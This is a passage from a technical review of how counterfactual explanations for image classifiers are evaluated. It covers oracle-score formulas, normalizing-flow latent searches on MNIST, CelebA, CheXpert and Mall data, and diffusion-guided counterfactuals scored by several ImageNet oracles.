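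FakeMNIST provides a clear test because every image has two labels, a new one marked by the white pixel and the original digit. The invertible-network method scored high on the new label and zero on the digit. The gradient and prototype-guided searches scored lower on the new label and high on the digit, so they had altered parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task.

The oracle score can miss irrelevant changes to an image. The oracle confirmed 88.3% of the gradient search's flips on FakeMNIST even though that method also altered the digits. An oracle trained on the new labels can be unaffected by a change to the digit, so its agreement shows only that the counterfactual contains enough of the relevant change. A person using the counterfactual to learn what the model uses would see both changes and might mistake the altered digit for part of the explanation.

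On faces, the invertible network had larger effects than the other methods on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, but all the methods had similarly small effects on smiling and high cheekbones. The prototype-guided search had little effect on any of the five labels. This agrees with its oracle score of 32.8% and suggests that most of its flips depended on the explained model's particular weights.

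The label variation score measures how far an output moves, whether or not it crosses a decision boundary. If an oracle's probability for "makeup" rises from 1% to 40%, the divergence is about 0.21, although the oracle still predicts "no makeup". A rise from 40% to 60% changes the prediction, but the divergence is only 0.03. The score is also the same whether the probability rises or falls. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* avoids these problems by checking whether the target attribute takes the requested value and the other attributes stay the same.

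Both approaches need labels for everything they monitor. If nobody has labelled the background of a photograph, no attribute classifier will detect that the counterfactual changed it.

### A different oracle, a different score

The MNIST results depend considerably on the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals twice, once with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5 and once with values between 0 and 1, and trained new evaluation models for each range. Rescaling pixels doesn't change what an image shows, but the gradient search's score fell from 73.4% to 48.3%. The prototype-guided search's score rose from 37.7% to 38.5%, and the invertible network's fell from 93.1% to 91.9%.

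So at least a quarter of the gradient search's counterfactuals went from agreement to disagreement. The 95% confidence interval around the original 73.4% extended less than one percentage point either way, but it covers variation among the test images, not the effect of training another oracle.

The order of the methods was more stable. It was the same for both pixel ranges. When Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with ten oracles trained from different random starts, the differences between methods remained statistically significant. All ten oracles had the same architecture, so the test doesn't show whether a different one would produce the same order. A single oracle may be enough to rank three methods this far apart, but a score of 73% is hard to interpret without details of the oracle used.

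### The method or the model

The gradient and prototype-guided searches explained an ordinary convolutional network, a common design for images, while the invertible-network method explained the invertible network. The higher scores in the bottom row of the table could therefore come from the method, the model it explained, or both. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study the measures, not find the best method.

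The oracle had the same architecture as the convolutional network. If a shared architecture makes transfer more likely, it helped the two methods with the lower scores. That makes the 93.1% more impressive, because those counterfactuals transferred to a very different kind of network. But an invertible network also has to learn what whole digits look like, which may leave fewer quirks for any method to exploit. Running the gradient search on the invertible network would help to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the network.

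*Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) compared several methods on one convolutional classifier, using Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with controlled variation in the thickness, slant and brightness of the digits. Two methods use a generator that draws a digit from a code for its label, and blend the original label's code with the target's. One tries 100 blends in order and stops at the smallest that flips the classifier. The other follows gradients and continues to favour a wider gap between the target class and its nearest rival, with a penalty on distance.

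Across ten oracles with different random starts, the gradient version had the higher oracle score. Both versions explained the same classifier, so the difference must come from how they search. The other version probably scored lower because it stops as soon as it crosses the explained model's boundary, and the oracle's boundary may be slightly further on. The invertible-network method in the 2021 experiments also went well past the boundary, which may explain part of its lead on MNIST and CelebA-HQ.

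### When the oracle is fooled as well

The gradient search's 82.8% on faces may include adversarial examples that also fooled the oracle, a risk that Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge. The oracle could also agree because the images contain faint patterns that actually correlate with makeup, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure of realism. They use a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a network's internal statistics for real and changed images. Lower values mean a closer match. On faces, the gradient search scored 206 and the invertible network 98. On MNIST, the gradient search scored better, at 50 against 91, although people would find the invertible network's digits more realistic. The oracle score ranked the two methods correctly on MNIST, while the realism measure separated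 them more clearly on faces.

Hvilshøj and colleagues left out studies with human judges because these are usually tied to one kind of data. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) included one in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, partly to assess the network they used as an oracle. They showed 20 participants counterfactuals made from 160 photographs of faces and asked whether the attribute in question was present.

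They also had a different goal, which was to find changes that flip the explained model's prediction without changing the attribute itself. Such changes reveal what else the model relies on, so an unchanged oracle prediction is a sign of success. Whether a low oracle score is bad therefore depends on whether the counterfactual is meant to show the target class or expose a fault in the model.

### One set of attempts, four results

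Later work has changed the formula, and scores with similar names can differ widely on the same data. They differ mainly in how they treat attempts that fail to flip the explained model's prediction. Let $x'_i$ be the result of attempt $i$ out of $N$, and $y_t$ its target class.

Väth and colleagues calculate the oracle score over all attempts, including failures. They also define the oracle target accuracy, which counts how often the oracle assigns the target class, whatever the explained model does:

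$$\text{OS}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=o(x'_i)\bigr],\qquad \text{OTA}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}\bigl[o(x'_i)=y_t\bigr]$$

Bender and colleagues return to flips only and use a distilled copy of the explained model, $f_d$, as the oracle. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that the copy reproduces. The non-adversarial flip rate counts the same confirmed flips but divides by all attempts:

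$$\text{NA}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_t]\;\mathbb{1}[f_d(x'_i)=y_t]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_t]},\qquad \text{NAFR}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_t]\;\mathbb{1}[f_d(x'_i)=y_t]$$

A made-up example with 100 attempts on a two-class task shows how the formulas differ. The method flips the explained model's prediction in 60 attempts and fails in 40.

| | Oracle assigns target class | Oracle assigns original class | Total |
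|---|---|---|---|
| Explained model flips | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explained model does not flip | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With the same oracle throughout, the results are:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among flips (original oracle score, non-adversarial rate) | 48 / 60 | 80% |
| Agreement over all attempts (OS) | (48 + 38) / 100 | 86% |
| Oracle target accuracy (OTA) | (48 + 2) / 100 | 50% |
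| Confirmed flips over all attempts (non-adversarial flip rate) | 48 / 100 | 48% |

The 86% is higher than the 80% because of the failures. In 38 of the 40 failed attempts, both networks still assign the original class, and the formula counts this as agreement. The overall figure is a weighted average of the agreement among flips and the agreement among failures:

$$0.6\times 80\%+0.4\times 95\%=86\%$$

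The more often a method fails, the closer its score comes to 95%. Suppose another method flips the explained model in only 10 of 100 attempts, and the oracle confirms 5 of those flips. If the networks agree on 95% of the failures, the method's score is $0.1\times 50\%+0.9\times 95\%=90.5\%$. This is higher than the original method's 86%, although the new method has only 5 confirmed flips instead of 48. A method that returned every image unchanged would score even higher.

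Väth and colleagues call the oracle score "not fit for purpose" because it counts agreement on any class, and they recommend the oracle target accuracy instead. In their experiments, which used photographs in 1,000 classes, failed attempts could also lower the score, because with so many classes two networks often give different wrong answers. One explained network assigned the target class in 45% of attempts. One oracle assigned the target class in 20% of all attempts but agreed with the explained network in only 5%.

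The same figures show a weakness of oracle target accuracy, which also counts attempts that didn't flip the explained model. Confirmed flips can't have exceeded 5% of attempts, so at least 15 of the 20 percentage points came from attempts that failed to flip it. In a more extreme test, Väth and colleagues tried to explain an untrained network. No attempt flipped the network, but oracles still assigned the target class in 14–23% of cases because the method also used a separate trained classifier to steer the changes. Those images may show the target class, but they don't explain the untrained network's decisions.

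Counting only flips has the opposite drawback, because it hides how often a method fails. In one of Bender and colleagues' tests, a method had a non-adversarial rate of 100% after flipping the explained model on only 3.4% of images. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) apply both rates to graphs such as molecules and call such a method faithful but insufficient. The few counterfactuals it finds are non-adversarial, but they reveal little about how the model behaves on the rest of the data.

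The original 2021 oracle scores leave out images where a method failed to change the explained model's answer. On FakeMNIST, the gradient search changed the answer for 68.1% of images and the oracle agreed on 88.3% of those, so the oracle confirmed a change for only about 60% of all images. For the prototype-guided search, the share was about 47%. On faces, where the answer changed more often, the shares were about 80% for the gradient search, 27% for the prototype-guided search and 89% for the invertible network.

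If a method makes several attempts per image, the score also depends on which attempts count. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) keep the attempt for which the explained model's confidence in the target class is highest, and use the number of original images as the score's denominator. This selection doesn't use the distilled copy's predictions, so it can't favour attempts because the copy confirms them.

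They also point out that a method could achieve a perfect non-adversarial flip rate by always returning a typical image of the target class. The other three scores would also be perfect if both networks classify that image correctly. None of the formulas measures whether the counterfactual resembles the original, so a distance measure is still needed.

They also do not check how the oracle classified the image before the change. If the oracle had already assigned the target class to 5 of the 48 originals behind the confirmed flips, only 43 counterfactuals changed its classification. This matters most for images near the boundary between classes, which are easy to flip and which an oracle is more likely to have misclassified before the change. Recording the oracle's classification of both the original and the counterfactual solves the problem.

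## Searching along the data manifold, checked by simple classifiers and a second U-Net

In the oracle tests on digits and faces, the highest-scoring method explained a different kind of network from its rivals, so its lead could have come from the method or the network. Dombrowski and colleagues removed this ambiguity by running two searches on the same trained network for each task, both looking for images that would change its answer. The input-space search changed the pixels directly, and the latent search moved along the data manifold. They then tested both sets of images on models that had played no part in either search. Because the explained network was the same, any difference in transfer must come from the search.

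### A generator that runs both ways

For the latent search, Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalizing flow as the generator. Like the network in *ECINN*, it is invertible, so it pairs every code $z$ in the latent space with exactly one image $x=g(z)$. The codes have as many coordinates as the images and follow a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in every coordinate.

Most networks can't run backwards, because different inputs can produce the same output. Gerken, in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals and Generative Models*, describes how a design called RealNVP avoids this. Each layer splits its input into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$. It leaves $x_a$ unchanged, and it rescales and shifts $x_b$ by amounts that depend on $x_a$:

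$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=x_b\odot e^{s(x_a)}+t(x_a)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are ordinary networks, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. To undo the layer, the flow computes $s$ and $t$ again from $y_a$, which equals $x_a$, then subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. It never has to invert $s$ or $t$, so they can be as complicated as necessary. The next layer changes the part that this one left unchanged.

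A flow also gives every image a probability density:

$$q(x)=q_Z\bigl(g^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $q_Z$ is the density of the codes, and the determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Training raises $q$ on real images without using class labels, so the flow learns what faces look like but not which ones count as blond. The invertible network in *ECINN* was itself the classifier, whereas this flow can work with any classifier that has gradients.

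### The search, step by step

For an original image $x$, an explained network $f$ and a target class $t$, the latent search works as follows:

1. Encode the image as $z=g^{-1}(x)$.
2. Decode the current code, run $f$ on $g(z)$, and compute how its output for the target class changes with $z$.
3. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that raises this output fastest.
4. Return $g(z)$ if $f$ now gives the target class a probability above 99%. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after a fixed number of steps (1,000 for faces and X-rays, 2,000 for digits).

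The procedure does not penalize distance from the original. To keep the counterfactual close, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on starting the search at the original and stopping as soon as it reaches the threshold. A threshold of 99% takes the image well past the boundary of $f$, so few counterfactuals should fail to transfer just because the oracle's boundary lies slightly further on. The input-space search uses the same threshold.

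### Why the search stays close to the data

A small latent step of size $\lambda$ changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x\approx\lambda\,JJ^{\top}\,\nabla f_t(x),\qquad J=\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}$$

The factor $J^{\top}$ comes from taking the gradient with respect to the code, and $J$ comes from decoding the new code. An input-space step would be $\lambda\nabla f_t(x)$. The two steps differ only by the matrix $JJ^{\top}$, which depends on the flow, not the classifier.

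Suppose data with two features have a spread of 1 along a line and 0.01 across it. A flow that fits them can multiply one code coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.01, so $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies movement across the line by 0.0001. If the classifier's gradient is $(1,3)$, as in the earlier three-network example, the input-space search moves three times as far across the line as along it. The latent search moves in the direction $(1, 0.0003)$ and hardly leaves the line.

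Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the data fill a region of thickness $\delta$ around a lower-dimensional manifold, and that the flow's distribution is close to that of the data. Under these assumptions, the entries of $JJ^{\top}$ for directions that lead off the manifold shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. A well-trained flow must put nearly all of its probability inside the thin region. The density of the codes has an upper limit, so the codes for that region must take up a substantial volume of the latent space. The flow must therefore stretch a thinner region more when it encodes images, and compress the off-manifold directions more when it decodes them.

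The theorem concerns a limit, so it gives no bound on how far a real search can stray. It also ignores terms of order $\lambda^2$, which could add up in a search with large steps. The volume argument alone doesn't rule out a flow that stretches the thin region lengthwise and folds it up inside the latent space, so the conclusion depends on trained flows not doing this. Dombrowski and colleagues checked their flows by computing the eigenvalues of $JJ^{\top}$ at 100 random points in each image dataset. A few were large and most were small, as expected if the flow compresses all but a few directions.

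They could measure the distance to the manifold exactly on an artificial dataset, a helix with a radius of 1 and a height of 8. The two classes were the upper and lower halves of the helix. They trained a flow and a small classifier on these points and compared 1,000 successful searches of each kind. The median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for the input-space searches, which is more than the helix's width, and 0.01 for the latent searches.

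The helix is an easy case because the flow can learn a one-dimensional curve almost perfectly. Nobody has a formula for the manifold of faces or chest X-rays, so the same measurement is impossible there. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used oracles. They consider a large study with human judges the most reliable test, and use newly trained models as a cheaper approximation.

### Fours, hair and hearts

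The classification tests used three kinds of images. The networks being explained were convolutional, and the oracles were support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

| Data | Change | Accuracy of explained network | Accuracy of oracle | Latent searches that reached 99% |
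|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 99% | 92% | 498 of 500 |
| CelebA | not blond to blond | 94% | 85% | 496 of 500 |
| CheXpert | healthy to cardiomegaly | 86% | 70% | 990 of 1,000 |

The input-space search reached the threshold about as often, on 492 of the 500 faces and on every digit and X-ray. With so few failures, a transfer rate is nearly the same whether it counts all attempts or only flips.

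The latent search produced changes that a person can describe, while the input-space search added faint noise. The latent search turned a 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top, and kept the slant and stroke thickness. On faces, it changed mainly the hair. On X-rays, it mostly brightened the centre of the picture, which made the heart look larger.

On all three datasets, the support vector machines assigned the target class more often to images from the latent search than to images from the input-space search. Dombrowski and colleagues show these rates in a bar chart, with the rate for the unchanged originals, and write that the latent counterfactuals "generalize significantly better". Gerken makes the stronger claim that the adversarial examples do not generalize to the support vector machines at all.

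### Correcting for a weak oracle

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without the oracle's accuracy, which is only 70% for the X-ray oracle. If that accuracy is the same for both classes, the oracle labels 30% of healthy X-rays as cardiomegaly, so a method that changed nothing would appear to succeed 30% of the time. A method that turned every healthy X-ray into a perfect example of cardiomegaly would reach only 70%, because the oracle misses 30% of real cases. An observed rate of 60% is therefore three quarters of the way from no effect to a perfect one.

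In general, let $a$ be the share of originals that the oracle already assigns to the target class, $b$ the share of real target-class images that it assigns there, and $r$ the share of counterfactuals. If a fraction $s$ of the counterfactuals are as good as real target-class images and the rest are no better than the originals, then

$$r=s\,b+(1-s)\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The overall accuracy isn't enough to apply it. Here are four made-up oracles that all assign the target class to 60% of the counterfactuals:

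| Accuracy on original class | Accuracy on target class | Expected range | Position of 60% in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 15–85% | 64% |
| 70% | 70% | 30–70% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 50–90% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 10–50% | 125% |

The last three oracles have the same average accuracy, yet a score of 60% could mean modest success or a better result than real images get. The digit oracle chooses among ten classes, so an 8% error rate doesn't mean that it labels 8% of fours as nines, since some of its errors involve the other eight digits.

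A result can exceed the top of the range because the search stops only when the explained network is 99% confident, so a counterfactual may be a more obvious case of cardiomegaly than the average real one. Real images that the explained network also assigns to the target class with 99% confidence would be a fairer ceiling. The lower end of the range has a similar problem, because Dombrowski and colleagues start from images that the explained network classifies correctly, and these are probably easier than average for the oracle too. Their bars for unchanged originals solve this problem by showing $a$ for the images that the search used.

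The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 990 X-rays and a rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.4, gives a margin of nearly 8 points for $s$. A stronger oracle would reduce this margin, which is a good reason to prefer one even when a weak oracle ranks the methods correctly.

Because $s$ summarizes all the counterfactuals in one number, a value of 75% could mean that three quarters of them were perfect and a quarter useless, or that all of them had changed most of the way. If the oracle gives a graded output, its output for each image can help distinguish the two cases.

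### Counting people in a shopping mall

The fourth test had a more precise oracle. It used the Mall dataset, which consists of video frames from a shopping centre with the position of every pedestrian's head marked by hand. Dombrowski and colleagues cut a 64-by-64-pixel section out of each frame and trained a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a compact summary and then expands it again. Their U-Net outputs a map of where heads are likely to be and a separate count of the people. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.63 heads. The oracle, a slightly larger U-Net, had a typical error of 0.72.

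Since a count has no decision boundary, the search pushes the predicted count towards a chosen value. It raised the count from an average of 0.7 to 10 in 100 images with few people, and lowered it from an average of 3.6 to 0.01 in another 100 images with many people. Both the input-space search and the latent search reached these values every time.

The oracle's counts for the latent counterfactuals were much closer to the targets than its counts for the originals or the adversarial examples. Its error of 0.72 heads is small compared with the changes it had to detect, at about 8% of the change from 0.7 to 10 and 20% of the change from 3.6 to nearly zero. The X-ray oracle, by comparison, gets three in ten images wrong.

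The maps provide more detail than a class label could. To locate the heads, Dombrowski and colleagues rounded the predicted count to a whole number, fitted that many bell-shaped peaks to the map, and took their centres. On the adversarial examples, the first U-Net marked heads where there was nobody, or missed people who were plainly visible. The second U-Net found the people who were there. On the latent counterfactuals, the two networks marked similar positions. This is stronger evidence than matching counts, because two networks could both count ten people and disagree about where they are. However, this evidence comes from a handful of selected images, whereas the counts cover all 200.

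In the counterfactuals with more people, pedestrians appear at the edge of the picture or grow out of areas that were already dark. In those with fewer, the search fills the gaps with floor, including the lines between the tiles. The target of ten people is high for this dataset. Even the images with many people averaged only 3.6, so the flow was probably trained on few or no scenes that crowded. The theorem about staying near the manifold applies to single small steps, and a search that takes many steps towards a rare value may end up where the flow had little training data.

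### Checks without an oracle

Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the changed images with real ones. For every changed digit, face and X-ray, they found the ten nearest test images, measured pixel by pixel, and counted how many had the target label, leaving out the original and keeping the classes balanced. For the Mall images, they averaged the true number of people in the three nearest training images. On every dataset, the neighbours of the latent counterfactuals matched the target better than those of the originals or the adversarial examples.

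This check has an advantage over an oracle because it uses human labels instead of a second network, so no network can be fooled. But an adversarial example was bound to do badly, because it stays so close to its original that the two have almost the same neighbours. On faces, the input-space search moved the image by an average of 2.8 units, while the average distance to other faces without blond hair was 41. The check therefore confirms that the latent search moved the image a visible distance in the right direction, but it reveals little about why the adversarial change worked on the explained network.

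The comparison was less one-sided when made with auto-encoders. IM1, which is related to the IM2 measure described earlier, divides the error of an auto-encoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. A value below 1 means the image looks more like the target class. On faces, the originals averaged 1.16, the adversarial examples 1.14 and the latent counterfactuals 0.81. On digits, the values were 2.25, 1.60 and 1.06, so even the latent counterfactuals looked slightly more like fours than nines by this measure.

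### What the failed transfers leave open

The successful transfers are more impressive because none of these oracles is the explained network retrained from a new random initialization. A support vector machine has little in common with a convolutional network, so a change that works on both is unlikely to depend on the weights or architecture of either.

The failures are harder to interpret. An adversarial example that doesn't flip a support vector machine's prediction may exploit either an accident of one training run or a sensitivity that convolutional networks share. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, for example, networks trained on the same images often made the same mistakes. Testing the example on a retrained copy of the explained network would distinguish the two possibilities. If the copy's prediction flipped and the support vector machine's did not, the change would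 exploit a sensitivity of that kind of network rather than of one set of weights.

The Mall experiment comes closer to this test because both models are U-Nets. Their disagreement about the adversarial examples is therefore better evidence that those changes were specific to the first network. However, the second U-Net was slightly larger, so random initialization was not the only difference between them.

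The size of the change is another complication. Dombrowski and colleagues report these average distances between the original and the changed image, both in pixels and in the flow's latent space:

| Data | Pixel distance, input-space search | Pixel distance, latent search | Latent distance, input-space search | Latent distance, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 4.8 | 42 | 35 |
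| CelebA | 2.8 | 19.1 | 474 | 138 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 13.7 | 356 | 65 |
| Mall, more people | 1.3 | 15.9 | 143 | 117 |
| Mall, fewer people | 1.3 | 11.0 | 161 | 79 |

The latent search changed the digits about twice as much as the input-space search did, and the other images about seven to twelve times as much. Szegedy and colleagues found that larger adversarial changes transferred far more often, so some of the latent search's advantage could come from making larger changes. One could test this by continuing the input-space search until it had changed each image as much as the latent search did, then running the oracle on the results. Random noise of the same size would be a useful second control. The low oracle scores of prototype-guided search suggest that size alone would not be enough for counterfactuals to carry over to the oracle.

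The adversarial changes are tiny in pixels but large in the flow's latent space. On MNIST, an adversarial example lies as far from its own original (a latent distance of 42) as from the average four. This supports the view that the input-space search leaves the data manifold. However, the comparison favours the latent search, because distance is measured in the latent space where that search takes place.

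A simple oracle can also agree because of brightness alone. The X-ray counterfactuals mostly brighten the centre of the image, and a classifier could respond to that without detecting the outline of the heart. Real enlarged hearts do brighten that area, so the oracle's agreement would be correct in that sense, but it would not confirm that the counterfactual shows the disease as a doctor would recognise it.

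### How much of the transfer comes from the flow?

Both searches use the same classifier and only one adds a flow, so any gain in transfer comes from the flow or from the larger changes it allows. The gain is useful to anyone who wants realistic counterfactuals, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of what the explained network has learned. A flow that can only produce realistic faces might turn a poor signal from the network into a convincing picture of blond hair.

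The flow was trained without labels, so the direction towards "blond" has to come from the classifier's gradient, but the flow determines how much weight each direction gets. Suppose two features vary along the manifold, with spreads of 10 and 1, and the classifier's gradient is $(1,5)$. Multiplying by $JJ^{\top}$, which is 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second, gives a step of $(100,5)$. The classifier is five times as sensitive to the second feature, yet the counterfactual changes the first one 20 times as much. Relative to each feature's spread, the changes are 10 and 5. This weighting can be defended, and it resembles how Wachter and colleagues scaled features in tabular data, but it comes from the data and not from the classifier that the counterfactual is meant to explain.

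Dombrowski and colleagues compared four search methods on CelebA, all using the same flow and classifier and stopping at 50% confidence. A method by Joshi and colleagues follows the same latent gradient but penalises differences from the original image. Its results stayed closer to the originals and transferred less well to the support vector machine. The prototype-guided search, which used the average of five similar target-class images as its prototype, lost much of the original image but transferred well. With the flow and classifier fixed, transfer seems to have depended on how far the search moved towards typical images of the target class, so a high transfer rate can mean less resemblance to the original.

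The prototype-guided result is also better than in the 2021 oracle tests, where the oracle confirmed only a third of that method's flips on faces. Those tests used an auto-encoder instead of a flow, but they also used a different task (makeup instead of hair colour) and a different oracle, so the flow is only one possible reason for the improvement.

*CeFlow* (2023) relies more on the flow, making counterfactuals for tabular data without a gradient search. It shifts the original's code along the difference between class averages, as *ECINN* does for images. If such a shift, computed from the true labels alone, transferred as often as a gradient search through $f$, the transfer rate would provide evidence about the data and the flow but almost none about $f$. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, the flow is designed to help counterfactuals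 transfer, and a user can ask for more agreement among models without retraining the flow.

The choice of flow may also matter. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021), the workshop version of the method, listed the method's dependence on the flow's architecture as an open question. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flow applied directly to pixels may learn how neighbouring pixels correlate rather than what the picture shows. Its method first compresses the image with an auto-encoder, then applies the flow to the compressed version to measure how probable the result is for the target class.

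Their results also show that a high probability under a flow doesn't guarantee a good image. In their test on CelebA faces, the method of Joshi and colleagues had the highest log density, −1,909, compared with −1,951 for their own method. But its images differed more from the originals on a perceptual measure (0.95 against 0.21, where lower is better) and were much less realistic by the Fréchet Inception Distance (443 against 124). A search can evidently find images that a flow rates as probable but other networks score poorly, just as it can with a classifier.

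The same uncertainty affects generators that don't invert exactly. Dombrowski and colleagues extended their method to auto-encoders and to generative adversarial networks, which can handle pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. With these generators, encoding and decoding a face changes it before the search begins. In one example the generator failed to reproduce an arm, and the backgrounds changed even more during the search. An oracle should therefore classify the decoded original as well as the real one, because a difference between the real picture and the counterfactual may come from the generator rather than the search. The same problem arises for later methods that use other generators, such as diffusion models, or flow matching in *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026).

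Replacing the explained network would answer this question more directly than replacing the generator. One could train a second classifier of the same design on randomly shuffled labels, run the latent search with it, and count how often the oracle assigns the target class to the results. Väth and colleagues did something similar with an untrained network, but a separate trained classifier steered their search. Dombrowski and colleagues use no such additional classifier, so the oracle should assign the target class about as often as it does for the unchanged originals. Any excess would measure how much the flow moves images towards the target class without useful guidance from a classifier.

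## Several oracles for photographs, chest X-rays and text

Väth and colleagues explained seven networks, including the untrained one, and scored the images for each network with several oracles. Their results therefore show how far the outcome depends on the choice of oracle and how much of it comes from the trained classifier that helped steer the search.

### Steering a diffusion model

The generator was a diffusion model. Its training adds random noise to photographs in many small steps, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a counterfactual, the method runs the original photograph through half of the noise steps, which removes fine detail but keeps the rough layout. It then removes the noise again while steering the image towards the target class. Each denoising step draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve, and the steering shifts the centre of that curve:

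$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y\mid x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\mu_\theta$ is the centre the diffusion model would use on its own, and $\Sigma_\theta$ is the spread of the curve. The gradient comes from the explained network, $y$ is the target class, and $s$ sets the steering strength. Most classifiers were not trained on noisy images, so at each step the diffusion model estimates the finished photograph and the classifier takes that estimate as input.

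The gradients of ordinary classifiers still look mostly like noise, so the method adds a helper. This is a robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, and its gradients correspond better to changes a person would recognise. Cone projection takes the helper's gradient and turns it until it lies within 30° of the explained network's gradient. If the two start further apart than that, the resulting direction is usually

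$$d\approx 0.87\,v+0.5\,w$$

where $v$ is the direction of the explained network's gradient and $w$ is the direction of the part of the helper's gradient that is perpendicular to $v$. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, in which case $w$ is nearly the same as the helper's own gradient. A substantial part of every step then comes from a network that the counterfactual isn't meant to explain. For an untrained network, $v$ is an arbitrary direction that should have little effect on any oracle, so all the useful guidance comes from the helper.

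### What the helper contributes

Väth and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes, including cheetah, mashed potato and coral reef, and generated counterfactuals of each photograph for 11 target classes. They repeated this for seven networks, with and without cone projection and with and without the estimate of the finished photograph, producing 92,400 images in total. Their main results use only the most similar target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah, so each percentage below is based on 300 images. Each cell lists the result with cone projection first, then the result without it. The "own answer" column shows how often the explained network assigned the target class, and the other columns show the oracle target accuracy.

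| Explained network | Own answer | AlexNet oracle | UNet oracle | ConvNeXt oracle | Swin oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper) | 84 / 84% | 72 / 72% | 76 / 76% | 69 / 69% | 66 / 65% |
| AlexNet | 99 / 98% | – | 43 / 6% | 38 / 8% | 39 / 10% |
| UNet | 99 / 95% | 48 / 21% | – | 57 / 30% | 53 / 27% |
| ConvNeXt | 95 / 83% | 36 / 6% | 40 / 5% | – | 54 / 20% |
| Swin | 90 / 71% | 41 / 11% | 45 / 6% | 64 / 28% | – |
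| SimCLR | 45 / 57% | 15 / 3% | 17 / 2% | 8 / 2% | 7 / 1% |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0 / 0% | 23 / 4% | 22 / 1% | 17 / 1% | 14 / 0% |

Without the helper, most of the trained networks gave the target class for the large majority of their images, but the oracles seldom did. Väth and colleagues conclude that the search then produces mostly adversarial examples. Cone projection makes no difference to the robust network because that network is also the helper.

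They report oracle agreement, which counts matching answers of any class, only with cone projection. Agreement is within five percentage points of the oracle target accuracy for the first five networks in the table, but it is 1–6% for SimCLR and at most 1% for the untrained network.

With an untrained network and no cone projection, any success comes from the diffusion model alone, which turned a cheetah into something an oracle labelled a leopard only 0–4% of the time. With cone projection, the untrained network reached 14–23%, and the helper accounts for the difference.

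SimCLR, a network that learned its features mainly from unlabelled images, scored below this level although it classifies 74% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In another test, Väth and colleagues kept the helper but computed gradients on the noisy images. SimCLR then no longer gave the target class for any image, yet its oracle scores rose to 24%, 22%, 15% and 14%, almost exactly those of the untrained network. Without a working gradient from SimCLR, the helper seems to have produced the same result as it does with the untrained network.

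For the other trained networks, the helper accounts for part of the score. ConvNeXt assigned the target class to 64% of the images made for Swin with the helper and 28% of those made without it. The helper with an untrained network scored 17%, so the two separate scores add up to only 45%. The combined score also exceeds the sum for AlexNet, UNet and ConvNeXt with every oracle in the table. An image counts only if it crosses the oracle's decision boundary, and the changes from the network and the helper can move it across together when neither would alone. The 64% therefore can't be divided cleanly between Swin and the helper, but a score of 20% for images made this way would be no evidence about the explained network, because the helper scores nearly that much with an untrained one.

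Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the explained network doesn't assign to the target class. This removes all of the untrained network's images, but not the helper's influence on the images that remain.

### Does low transfer count against the network?

The robust network reached 65–76% without a helper, far above the rest. Väth and colleagues interpret the others' low scores as a sign that most of the networks rely on features that don't really matter for the class. They think users should trust these networks less, even when their accuracy is high.

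This is only one possible reading. The robust network had the most transferable counterfactuals but was the least accurate trained network in the comparison, classifying 58% of photographs correctly, compared with 88% for ConvNeXt. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, some of what ConvNeXt responds to may be predictive even though people can't see it. The robust network's images also changed more, and larger changes transfer more easily. Their perceptual distance from the originals was 0.38, compared with 0.29–0.34 for the other trained networks.

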